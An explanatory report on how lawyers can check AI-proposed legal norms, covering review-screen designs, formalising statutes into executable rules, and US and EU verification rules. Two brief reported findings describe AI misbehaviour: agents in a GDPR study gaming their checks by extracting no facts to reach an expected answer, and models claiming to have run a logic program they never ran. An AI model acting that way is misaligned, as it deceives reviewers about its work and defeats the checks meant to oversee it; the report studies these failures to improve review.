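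The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts, so this experiment does not show that reading less caused harm. It also cannot show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. But together with Kim and colleagues' results, it supports showing the full text of the provision on screen and keeping the machine's reason short. That should help reviewers catch misread provisions and missed elements, but not an exception in a provision that the system never displays.

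### Highlighting and summaries

Highlighting directs the reader to parts of the original text, while a summary offers a replacement for it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an experiment with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about their contents and merits. Students were randomly given highlighting, a one-sentence summary, both or neither.

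Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, compared with just over 22 for those without help, a saving of about 30%. Accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in every group. Summaries alone saved no time, and students with both aids were slower than those with highlighting alone.

The highlighting came from a Thomson Reuters tool that wrote the summaries and shaded each word of the complaint according to how much it had influenced the summary. The choice of what to highlight can matter. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked such summaries. Shading words by influence cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, but shading the words that the summary shared with the complaint saved no time.

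The students took part between January and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and today's summaries can be longer and better. The researchers also used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had judged ready to publish, which was true of 58 of the 100 they considered. The experiment therefore shows that good highlighting can save time, but it did not test whether highlighting helps readers catch a machine's mistakes.

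Highlighting could help the reviewer of a proposed norm find the elements of a long provision. But a system that has missed an exception is unlikely to highlight it, and it cannot highlight an article that is not on the screen. In a parallel study with the same students, highlighting did not change how they divided their time between the parts of a complaint. Readers of the Massachusetts statute might therefore still reach the exception, which is at the end of the same section.

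### Splitting the norm into elements

A screen can list each element of a norm beside the fact that satisfies it. The reviewer can then see from an empty space that an element has no supporting fact. Dividing a norm into elements is also a first step towards executable rules.

The court tool divides each legal requirement into smaller questions, which the reviewer decides separately. A case fails the requirement if it fails any of them. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist may have improved accuracy by itself, but they did not test students without one.

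Other evidence comes from general office work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which dividing a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify and steer the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. The group whose review step focused on the plan's assumptions most accurately judged whether the work contained errors, but this advantage was not uniform after adjusting for differences between participants.

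The list of elements has to come from the provision, because a model that misses an element will also leave it off its own list. Even a complete list can mislead when an exception applies. In the deposit example, the screen would show the letting, the deposit, the end of the letting and the missed deadline, each with a supporting fact, so Article 10 would look better supported than it did in a plain paragraph.

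A second list could reduce this danger by showing the facts that match no element. For Article 10, it would contain the ten-week letting and the landlord's failure to send an itemised list. The reviewer would then have a reason to ask whether any provision makes those facts relevant. This idea is untested, and it works only if the system has recorded the decisive fact.

### Neighbouring articles and rejected candidates

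Showing the articles around a proposed norm restores some of the context that experts use when they search a code by its headings. Showing only the closest match in wording can also hide that it is the wrong source. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a decision can closely resemble a query and still be irrelevant because a later decision overruled or limited it.

The system can also show the candidates it considered and rejected. Fok and Weld give a theoretical reason for this, using a harder maze with three exits. The AI says which exit is closest and draws the route to it. The drawing proves that the route exists, but not that it is the shortest, so the person still has to find the other routes. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, but they did not test this. Choosing a norm is similar, because a reviewer who sees that Article 10 fits the facts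 still doesn't know whether another provision takes priority.

Bansal and colleagues tested something close to this by explaining the AI's two most likely answers instead of one. In a pilot study, people followed wrong advice less readily when they saw both explanations. In the main study, final accuracy did not differ significantly between one explanation and two. They also tried showing the second explanation only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People may have become more doubtful without knowing the right answer.

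The second candidate would be a provision that lawyers could read and apply, so it might be more useful to them than an argument about a beer review. But the rejected candidates will include Article 12 only if the system's search retrieved it. Showing the neighbouring articles in the order of the code avoids this problem when the exception is nearby, but not when it is in another code or a court decision, as with the waiver of a Colombian commercial agent's payment.

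### Showing uncertainty

A confidence score could help the reviewer see which proposals need the most care. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's answer with a confidence score did better than unaided people on all three tasks. No group saw the answer without the score, so the experiment does not show how much the score itself helped. For the review tasks, the researchers had adjusted the scores using examples with known answers, so that they better reflected how often the AI was right. To adjust scores this way, a legal AI system would need many solved cases from the same field. Models' own statements of confidence are a poor substitute, as John and colleagues found with Indian contract law.

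Another approach is to mark uncertain words. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 crowd workers answered questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's advice and answered again. One group saw the advice with words shaded red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. Another group saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. A third saw ordinary advice followed by a fixed reminder to verify it.

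On the law-school questions, the shading and the implied answer helped people keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. They also seemed to make people ignore more correct advice, though that difference was not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of following correct advice to following wrong advice, and it did not do so for the beans. There were only two law-school questions. A reminder that appears on every screen may also lose its effect over months of use.

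The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from this research that extra friction can change how much people rely on advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. It also concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour, although the reminder in this experiment did change behaviour.

Written explanations of uncertainty have not clearly helped reviewers. In a study by Warren and colleagues, one group saw an explanation of which parts of the evidence agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty. That group used 32% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 36% in the group without an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants found the explanations confusing.

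Shading also doesn't reveal a missed exception. A model can assign a high probability to "Article 10" as the next phrase in its answer and still miss Article 12, which has no words on the screen to shade. A notice describing the search would be more useful, such as one saying that the system searched the tenancy code but not court decisions.

### Answering before seeing the proposal

A screen can hide the proposal until the reviewer has named the provisions that seem to govern the case. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think about the problem before they can accept an answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, in single decisions such designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias. The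 failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy demanding thought.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* cannot settle whether answering before seeing the advice helps, because every participant did so, but it does show that answering first offers limited protection against wrong advice. Participants got 36% of the law-school questions right alone and 46% after seeing advice that was right half the time. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. The physicians in the medical study described earlier also answered first, and still abandoned most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support wrong advice.

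In law, the case for this design is stronger when the reviewer knows the field. A tenancy lawyer who reads "ten weeks" may think of the rule on short lettings before Article 10 appears. But if the lawyer and the system miss the same exception, their agreement will make both answers seem better supported than they are. An office that records first answers can also compare them with final answers to see how often the system leads its lawyers away from a correct norm.

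Some lawyers already want to work in this order. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, public defenders said they should still do their own research outside the AI's answers. One would use AI to start the research and learn the right vocabulary, while a person kept directing the search.

### What Chinese practitioners asked for

Guan, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research*, watched or interviewed five Chinese legal practitioners, mostly junior lawyers, to learn how they search for earlier court decisions. They moved back and forth between choosing search terms, reading decisions and taking notes. To judge a decision, they usually first read the court's opinion and the issues in dispute, and read the facts only if the opinion and issues looked relevant.

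They wanted help with particular steps. Two asked for AI to suggest search terms, but wanted to choose among them and run the search themselves. This would help with a problem one of them described, that lawyers have to search twice because some courts write "year-end bonus" and others "annual performance bonus". Another wanted the tool to extract only the facts and legal views related to the issue at hand. They also had to switch repeatedly between programs. One switched seven times between the browser and a text editor to refine a single note.

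They worried mainly about invented material and omissions. One thought a direct summary was "very likely" to overlook a point, and would use summaries at the start but not to decide a specific issue. Guan and colleagues responded with a prototype that lets users control the search terms, move between a short description and the full decision, and save useful decisions in a table.

Five people are too few to represent the profession, and the researchers did not test whether the prototype improves anyone's work. The study also concerns precedents rather than proposed norms. Even so, the requests suit the review of proposed norms, because a lawyer who controls the search terms can notice that they omit the ten weeks.

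### A review screen for the deposit example

The following screen combines several of these features. Nobody has tested it, and the times are rough estimates for a lawyer who knows tenancy law.

| Part of the screen | What the lawyer sees or does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Reads the facts and names the likely provisions before the proposal appears | 3 minutes |
| Proposal | Reads Article 10 in full, with a fact beside each element | 2 minutes |
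| Unused facts | Sees that the letting lasted ten weeks and that the landlord sent no list | 1 minute |
| Neighbouring provisions | Reads Articles 11 and 12, and any provision elsewhere that refers to Article 10 | 2 minutes |

The system automatically displays the neighbouring articles, so Article 12 appears in full even if the search did not rank it highly. The lawyer can see why Article 12 matters from the list of unused facts, which includes the ten weeks. Before accepting the proposal, the lawyer must mark each neighbouring provision as "applies", "does not apply" or "unsure".

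If the lawyer marks Article 12 as applicable, the screen should reject Article 10 and open a new search for the rules that govern the letting. That research takes extra time, but it is needed for the case anyway. The screen would still miss an exception in another code that never refers to the deposit rules, so it should also list the sources the system searched.

The full review takes eight minutes, compared with two for reading the proposal alone. For 20 proposals, that is 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 40 minutes. An office could ask for a first answer on only one proposal in five, chosen at random, which would cut the total to 1 hour 52 minutes. The unused facts and neighbouring provisions would still appear every time, adding three minutes per proposal.

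## Does turning a provision into explicit rules make it easier to check?

A system can turn a provision into explicit if-then rules instead of explaining it in a paragraph. A language model drafts the rules, a conventional program applies them to the facts of a case, and an expert reviews the rules. This translation, which researchers call formalisation, makes conditions and exceptions easier to see, and the program applies them the same way every time. But the reviewer must also check whether the rules mean the same as the statute.

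### The deposit example as three rules

The three invented articles on tenants' deposits could become these rules:

```
Rule 1  IF      the tenant paid a deposit, the letting has ended
                and 30 days have passed
        THEN    the landlord must have returned the deposit
        UNLESS  the letting is excluded

Rule 2  IF      the landlord sent an itemised list within 14 days
        THEN    the landlord may make deductions
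        UNLESS  the letting is excluded

Rule 3  IF      the letting lasted less than three months
        THEN    the letting is excluded
```

The letting lasted ten weeks, so Rule 3 excludes it and Rule 1 produces no duty to return the deposit. A reviewer can change ten weeks to four months and run the program again to see that the duty now applies, which is impossible with a written explanation.

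The UNLESS line also gives exceptions a fixed place, so a reviewer who finds it empty has a reason to ask what belongs there. The program cannot detect a missing exception. Without Rule 3 and the two UNLESS lines, it would apply its remaining rules correctly and conclude that the landlord owes the money.

A missing fact can have the same effect. These programs often treat any fact missing from the list as not established. If the model that extracted the facts left out the ten weeks, Rule 3 would not apply and the duty would stand. This default often suits the law, because the party relying on an exception usually has to prove it, but here a clerical error would determine the legal conclusion.

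### Five AI agents and the GDPR

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, tried the approach on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. One AI agent, the drafter, received an article of the regulation and invented a case of 200 to 300 words ending in a yes-or-no question. It also wrote the rules and extracted the facts. A conventional program then applied the rules to the facts to answer the question.

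Four more agents each scored the result from 0 to 100. The first assessed whether the case was realistic and relevant to the article, the second checked the form of the rules, the third repeated the reasoning, and the fourth judged whether the rules captured the law. The drafter received their comments and tried again until the average score passed 70. This test is lenient, because a draft that scored 95 on the first three checks and zero on capturing the law would pass with an average of 71.

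The automated checks passed 400 samples, from which human annotators picked 120 that seemed clear and unambiguous. Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning divided these among themselves and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert reviewed. No two annotators judged the same sample, so the study does not measure agreement between them. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many cases were good, so their results show which errors got past the automated checks but not how often.

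One successful example involved Article 20, which lets people take their data to another service. A customer of a fitness app asked for her data in a usable format, and the company offered only screenshots or PDF summaries. Under the rules, the right applied if a person requested personal data about themselves and the processing was automated and based on consent or a contract. The only exception was harm to other people's rights. The program correctly concluded that the customer had the right, and the rules kept this separate from whether the company had respected it.

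### Why some norms needed people

Article 20 suits this format because a short list of conditions triggers it, and a case description can state each one directly.

Exceptions were harder because many apply only to certain people and purposes. In one case, a manufacturer hired an outside provider to run health checks on its machine operators. The GDPR allows health professionals to process health data for occupational medicine, but the manufacturer's personnel department wanted the workers' anxiety scores and medication details. The rules applied the exception to the health programme as a whole, and so allowed the personnel department to use the data. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the law requires the exception to be assessed separately for each organisation and purpose. The same mistake can affect any duty that depends on a person's role.

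Duties that people breach by doing nothing raise a different problem, because a list of facts mainly records what happened. If "the landlord sent a list" is missing from the facts, the landlord may not have sent one, or the case description may not have mentioned it. The drafter has to record the failure to act as a separate fact, and the reviewers found cases where the agents had not done so.

Some rules also turned a procedural safeguard into a condition of the right itself. A company may check who is asking before it hands over personal data, but one set of rules made a completed identity check part of the test for the Article 20 right, so a person whose check was pending did not have that right. Agents sometimes manipulated the process to reach the expected answer, for example by extracting no facts so that the program could not establish the conclusion.

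The rules in these cases were often well formed and consistent. To find the errors, a reviewer had to know the law.

### The faults experts found in PROLEG rules

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* examines the drafting step more closely. PROLEG is a programming language for legal reasoning that separates general rules from exceptions, much as the deposit rules do. The researchers gave Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the grounds for lawfully processing personal data, to a custom version of ChatGPT-5. In one fixed prompt, they asked the model to gather related provisions, combine them into a detailed rule, restate it in if-then form and write a PROLEG program. Legal experts reviewed the if-then rules, and PROLEG specialists reviewed the code.

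| Fault | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Content moved between rules | Put the duty to be able to prove consent in the main rule, but the right to withdraw consent in a sub-rule |
| General condition tied to one ground | Added compliance with the GDPR's general principles to the rule on contracts, although it applies to all processing |
| Degree turned into yes or no | Stated that consent is not freely given if a service depends on unnecessary consent, although this is one factor among several |
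| Scope narrowed | Limited "vital interest" to life or physical integrity |
| Condition dropped | Omitted, from a sub-rule on steps before a contract, that the individual must have requested them |
| Words added | Inserted "without an EU legal mandate", a phrase absent from the source |

A program with any of these faults could still run. Some faults change who wins a case, while others mainly make the rules harder to compare with the statute. For instance, a reviewer looking for the right to withdraw consent would have to know that it was in a sub-rule.

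At least one of the faults is debatable. The legal experts thought a vital interest could include private property, but recital 46 in the GDPR's preamble refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person. This is close to the model's wording, so another expert might have accepted the rule.

The search for related provisions also gave slightly different results when the researchers repeated it. For consent, the model found the most directly related provisions but missed parts of Articles 22 and 49, which deal with automated decisions and data transfers abroad. This resembles the failure to find Article 12 in the deposit example. Converting the provisions the model did find into rules could not supply the missing ones. The study covers one article and one model and does not count the faults, so it gives no error rate.

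### What a formal proof guarantees

Heydari and Leowald (2026) argue in *Closing the Loop* that software can take over much of the checking. They borrow their approach from mathematics, where a language model proposes a proof and a small, separate program accepts or rejects each step. In their legal version, a language model translates the law into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for statutes. A checking program then looks for conflicts and gaps in the rules and tests whether they meet stated requirements, such as that a tax bill can never be negative. If the rules pass, the result is certain to follow from them.

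Their best example is calculating deadlines under the German Civil Code. Suppose a one-month period starts with an event on January 31, 2026. The day of the event does not count. There is no February 31, so the period ends on the last day of February, which is a Saturday. If the deadline is for making a declaration or a payment, it moves to Monday, March 2. A program with the right rules will avoid the mistakes people make in such calculations. The checker can also prove general statements, such as that no deadline falls before the event that started it.

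But the same checker would approve the deposit rules without Article 12, because they give an answer for every letting, contain no conflict and produce no absurd dates. It would then certify that the landlord in the ten-week case must return the deposit under Article 10. The proof would show that this conclusion follows from the rules, which nobody had disputed, but not whether the rules state the law faithfully.

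The program also cannot resolve vague terms. The Massachusetts exclusion for short lettings requires a vacation or recreational purpose. If a tenant rents a beach house for ten weeks and works remotely from it, a person or a language model has to tell the program whether that purpose qualifies. Heydari and Leowald accept this limit, and for vague tests they promise only that the argument addresses every required step in the right order. They expect court decisions to settle more of these questions over time, though someone would still have to judge whether a new case resembles the old ones.

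They also acknowledge that the formal rules may differ from the law, which they call the specification gap. They propose to narrow it by comparing results with worked examples from legal commentaries, generating test cases automatically and showing the code beside the statute. They rightly argue that other legal AI systems have the same problem and can also miscalculate or invent sources. But translation into code creates new opportunities for error, as the PROLEG study shows, and a system that simply quotes the statute avoids those. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with existing systems.

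Strict logic can also reject conclusions that lawyers would accept. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, re-examined 400 examples from confidentiality agreements, each pairing a clause with a possible conclusion. In 89 of them, the conclusion had originally been labelled as proved or disproved by the clause, but the clause's words alone did neither. One clause, for example, limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". It does not strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the purpose of the disclosure might not be stated there. To close such gaps, someone has to write the missing assumption into the rules, and a reviewer then has to decide whether the law supports it.

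The same study found that language models sometimes reported a result as if they had run the logic program when they had not. A reviewer who relies on a formal check should therefore see the program's own output.

### Checking rules by the cases they decide

Formalisation works very well when someone already knows the right answers. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines. GPT-6 got 66% of tax returns right when it worked them out directly with web search, while a program it wrote from the forms in a single pass got 95% right. The researchers then ran the program on human-written returns and had the model rewrite the function for any line that came out wrong. After the repairs, the program was correct on all 51 returns in a separate test set. The older GPT-5.5 reached only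 17.5% in a single pass, so results from earlier models may understate what is now possible.

Tax forms make this easier because the tax authority has already interpreted the statute and divided the calculation into numbered lines. The completed returns also show the right value for each line. Articles 10 to 12 have no worked examples like these until a lawyer writes them. Even then, the examples would reveal the missing exclusion only if the lawyer thought to include a short letting.

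Running the rules is a better check than comparing their structure. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compared rules written by GPT-5.1 with those behind a Dutch government website that tells people whether they need an environmental permit. The model received the legal text and a list of the questions and possible outcomes. Its rules gave the official result in 51% to 53% of test scenarios on average. For a provision on wind turbine noise, its rules were close in structure to the official version (a similarity of 0.85 out of 1), but the results matched in only 30% of scenarios. For alarm systems, the model left out redundant steps, so the similarity was only 0.37, but every result matched. The tests gave rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones, so the averages do not show how often a member of the public would get a wrong answer.

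Most statutes have no official version written as explicit rules against which a translation could be checked. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) instead compares several translations with one another. Nine language models each formalised ten provisions of EU law. Software then searched for combinations of facts on which two versions gave different answers, and a language model turned selected combinations into short stories. Of the 304 pairs of versions that overlapped enough to compare, about half gave different answers on at least one case.

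In one story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' rules prohibited this under the EU's AI Act, and four other models' rules allowed it. The results differed because the rules treated an exception for law enforcement differently, and legal commentators disagree about the same clause. A lawyer can consider the story without reading any code, which makes the method promising for review, although Vernie and Grabmair did not test it with lawyers.

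In the deposit example, a version with Rule 3 and a version without it would disagree about a ten-week letting, and the software would find that case. If every version lacked Rule 3, the software would find no disagreement. This is a real risk because the nine models were given only the text of the provision they were translating, so none could have found an exception in another article. Versions can also agree on the right answer even when one contains a mistake. In a case about a gym contract, one model's rules gave the correct result despite misinterpreting part of the definition in the same way as the rules that gave the wrong result.

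### Can lawyers read the rules?

Fully formalizing a simple rule can make it unreadable. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces a logical formula for a one-sentence rule that anyone who is blond or is not wearing a tie must leave the room. The formula is four lines of symbols long, and Wiles remarks that no lawyer will ever write it.

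Catala is easier to read because the code appears beside the statute. *Catala* includes a small test with 18 French law graduate students who had never programmed. They read a translation of part of a US tax provision in which the researchers had reversed a comparison sign, so that "at most" became "at least". After ten minutes of reading and 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law. Only two of them had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour session, and the students did not know US tax law. But the result is a warning about review, because five students were ready to approve a rule with its condition reversed. Catala's designers want lawyers to review code while working alongside a programmer, and do not expect them to write it alone.

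FLINT, a notation from the Netherlands, is meant for legal experts. Its users read a legal source, identify the acts, duties and facts in it, and copy the relevant phrases into tables called frames. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, describe eFLINT, the executable language that software experts use to run such norms. They say plainly that eFLINT itself is not suitable for legal experts. A simplified frame for Article 10 might look like this:

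| Part of the frame | Content |
|---|---|
| Duty | Return the deposit |
| Who owes it | The landlord |
| Who can claim it | The tenant |
| What creates it | The end of the letting |
| What ends it | Repayment |
| When it is breached | 30 days pass without repayment |

The frame addresses two of the weaknesses Nguyen and colleagues found. It names the person who owes the duty, so a reviewer can see when a rule confuses two roles, and it has a place for a breach by inaction. But someone who fills it in from Article 10 alone will miss the exclusion in Article 12. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also point out that interpreting the law and deciding how the facts fit its terms remain subjective. Only the last step, applying the interpretation to the facts, is automatic.

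Whether lawyers catch more errors in a frame than in the statute remains to be tested. *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen, 2025) provides some evidence of what users want, from interviews with seven people who handle administrative cases or turn laws and policies into working procedures. Most wanted a link from each case to the relevant legal sources. The prototype, which runs on eFLINT, did not yet have these links, so a user who doubted a rule had to find the article separately.

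## What checking do courts and professional rules require, and is it worth the cost?

Lawyers who use AI remain responsible for the result. In the United States, most of the recent court rules on AI require a person to confirm that the authorities cited in a filing exist and that the quotations are accurate. They rarely address authorities that the filing should have cited but did not. The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on the companies that supply AI tools to courts and on the courts that use them.

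### What American rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued national guidance in 2024 in Formal Opinion 512. As Williams explains, the opinion advises lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output. How much they should verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may verify less if earlier tests of the tool give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

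In March 2026, New York's court system adopted Part 161, a policy on AI in court filings that took effect on June 1. The policy permits AI and contains a model rule that each judge may adopt. Where a judge has adopted the rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document, including people without a lawyer, must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Their signature certifies that the review took place.

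Florida's Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515(d)(2) on May 28, 2026. *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026) reports that attorneys must now certify that all the legal authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

The Tenth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule of this kind. It published the rule on November 20, 2026, and its *FRAP and Local Rules* page gives January 1, 2027 as the starting date. According to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news report that draws on Reuters, filers must verify that every authority exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions cited support the argument. The rule covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. Press accounts do not make clear whether every filing needs the certification or only those prepared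 with AI. The court can respond to a violation by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or imposing a fine, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026).

The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted documents that broke this requirement, as InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports.

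Courts also differ on who must do the checking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* applies to every filing and accepts a review by "the filer or another human". In California, the reviewer has to be a lawyer. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a July 2026 decision that Reason reproduces in large part, a lawyer had used AI to add material to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify the quotations, but she thought he had already done so, and the brief was filed with fictitious quotations. The Court of Appeal held that leaving the check to her would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because lawyers must read the authorities they cite. The judges also thought the quotations should have made him suspicious, because they stated exactly the point he wanted to make and he had not found them when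 he researched the same issue in the trial court.

More states are adopting or considering such rules. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's duty to verify extends to evidence produced by AI and that violations can end a case. The Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reports that a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is considering a verification requirement.

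| Instrument | Who must check | What it expressly covers |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyers | AI output, in proportion to the tool and the task |
| New York's model rule | Lawyers and self-represented parties, where the judge adopts it | Fabricated cases, statutes or other material |
| Florida Rule 2.515(d)(2) | Lawyers | Existence and accuracy of cited authorities |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Lawyers and self-represented parties | Existence of authorities, accuracy of quotations, support for the argument |

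In the deposit example, suppose the tenant's lawyer files a claim that quotes Article 10 accurately but overlooks Article 12. The claim would pass the specific citation checks in New York and Florida. It would probably pass the Tenth Circuit's too, since Article 10 supports the argument when read alone.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is older and more general, comes closer to covering the mistake. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports its legal claims. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Overlooking an exception two articles away could well breach that duty. If the exception were in another code, a court would have to decide how much research was reasonable.

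### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret the law and apply it to the facts of a case. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) attributes this classification to concern about the quality and fairness of court proceedings. A tool that proposes governing provisions to a judge closely fits the description, but a law firm's use of the same tool to advise a client does not by itself make it high-risk.

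Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for giving only the provider a duty to enable awareness of the bias, although psychological research also traces the bias to individual and organisational causes. A software company cannot, for example, control how many cases a court gives each clerk.

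They also expect enforcement to be difficult. To show that a person relied too heavily on a system, a regulator needs to know what the right decision was, which is hard or impossible to establish for many decisions. If the system proposed a norm, the regulator would first have to prove that another norm governed the case. Even full compliance would not ensure that reviewers catch errors, because a person can know about automation bias and still follow wrong advice.

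These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as justice, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026.

### Rules that assume missing evidence

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, examined the rules, ethics opinions, reports and training materials that guide the state's lawyers and judges. He starts from the duty to verify in proportion to the tool and the task. To meet that duty, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at the task and how often a reviewer notices the failure, but for most legal tasks nobody has measured either rate.

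Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a report on access to justice advises legal aid organisations to define their own. The state bar association's ethics guidelines acknowledge that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, but still instruct lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security".

Williams finds that institutions rely on procedures such as written policies, training courses, small pilot tests and human review. Each can be useful, but none measures how often errors get through. An office that pilots a tool on a few documents rarely shares the results, and a software update can soon make them obsolete. Appointing a specialist does not solve the problem, because the specialist has no body of evidence to consult. The New York courts approve AI tools for their staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically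 safe, not that it suits a particular legal task.

Testing therefore falls to offices with little time for it. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that New Jersey's public defenders tried generative AI for their daily work and found invented material, poor handling of legal nuance and incomplete answers. People without lawyers are in an even weaker position. They have the same duty to review in New York courtrooms where the model rule applies, but Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. Many seem to rely on such text. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026.

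Williams's argument applies better to some rules than to others. A lawyer can obey a duty to read every cited authority without knowing the tool's error rate. The rate matters when a rule allows less checking of a reliable tool, as Opinion 512 does, or when the lawyer must decide how long to look for an exception that may not exist. Some evidence on detection has also begun to appear, including from the Los Angeles court trial, although the law in that trial was settled in advance.

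### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*: a policy that nobody followed

In the Mississippi case mentioned earlier, a Louisiana attorney sued the City of Aberdeen over legal fees, and the lawyers on both sides filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. The *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes how this happened.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm. In 2025 the firm had adopted a policy requiring its attorneys to verify the output of its AI research tool independently, and most of the training courses she attended that year had covered AI. She still filed two documents containing four invented citations, none of which she had checked. The court also found that she knew the tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

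The plaintiff's lead lawyer practised alone and had no AI policy. She made the same mistake with a different tool. In March 2026, two months after apologising to the court, she filed AI-generated documents with invented authorities in another case. Each side also had a local lawyer who had not checked the citations in filings that bore their signature.

The court fined the city's lead lawyer $3,500 and the plaintiff's lead lawyer $2,500, and barred both from its cases for two years. It fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case. It also ordered the plaintiff's lead lawyer to take a course on AI. The lawyer with the policy was a different one, who had already been trained, though Williams mentions the policy and the course as if they concerned the same lawyer.

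Williams points out that the policy required verification but did not specify how much was enough for this tool and task. That omission was probably not the cause, since the lawyer had verified nothing. The case is good evidence that partners can ignore their own firm's policy, but it does not show how many errors a careful reviewer would miss.

The city's lawyer also stressed that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were invented, but the court gave her no credit for this. Its approach makes sense as a deterrent, but a lawyer can be punished for citing a fake case even when the rule she states is correct, and a wrong rule may go unnoticed if the citation is genuine.

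Opinions differ on whether such penalties make lawyers check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that they do, because skipping the check now costs lawyers more than doing it. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the courts' inconsistent approach, with sanctions ranging from warnings to fines of nearly $60,000, has done little to stop fake citations. Henderson has since reported that the number of such cases fell worldwide in 2026. Damien Charlotin, who tracks them, attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models. The decline is in invented citations, so it does not show that lawyers have become better at finding missed exceptions.

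### Finding what the output leaves out

Williams's claim that only redoing the work can reveal an omission leaves out some cheaper, partial remedies.

One option is an independent search. The New York City Bar Association already advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research. In the deposit example, the lawyer could search the code for rules on short lettings, or read the articles on the scope of the deposit rules, and find Article 12 within minutes. The search should start from the facts, because a lawyer who reuses the system's search terms may repeat its omission.

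Suppose a system misses a decisive exception in 10 of every 100 cases, and a lawyer's independent search finds seven of the missed exceptions, leaving three errors. These figures are invented, and the search will find fewer if the lawyer tends to miss the same exceptions as the system.

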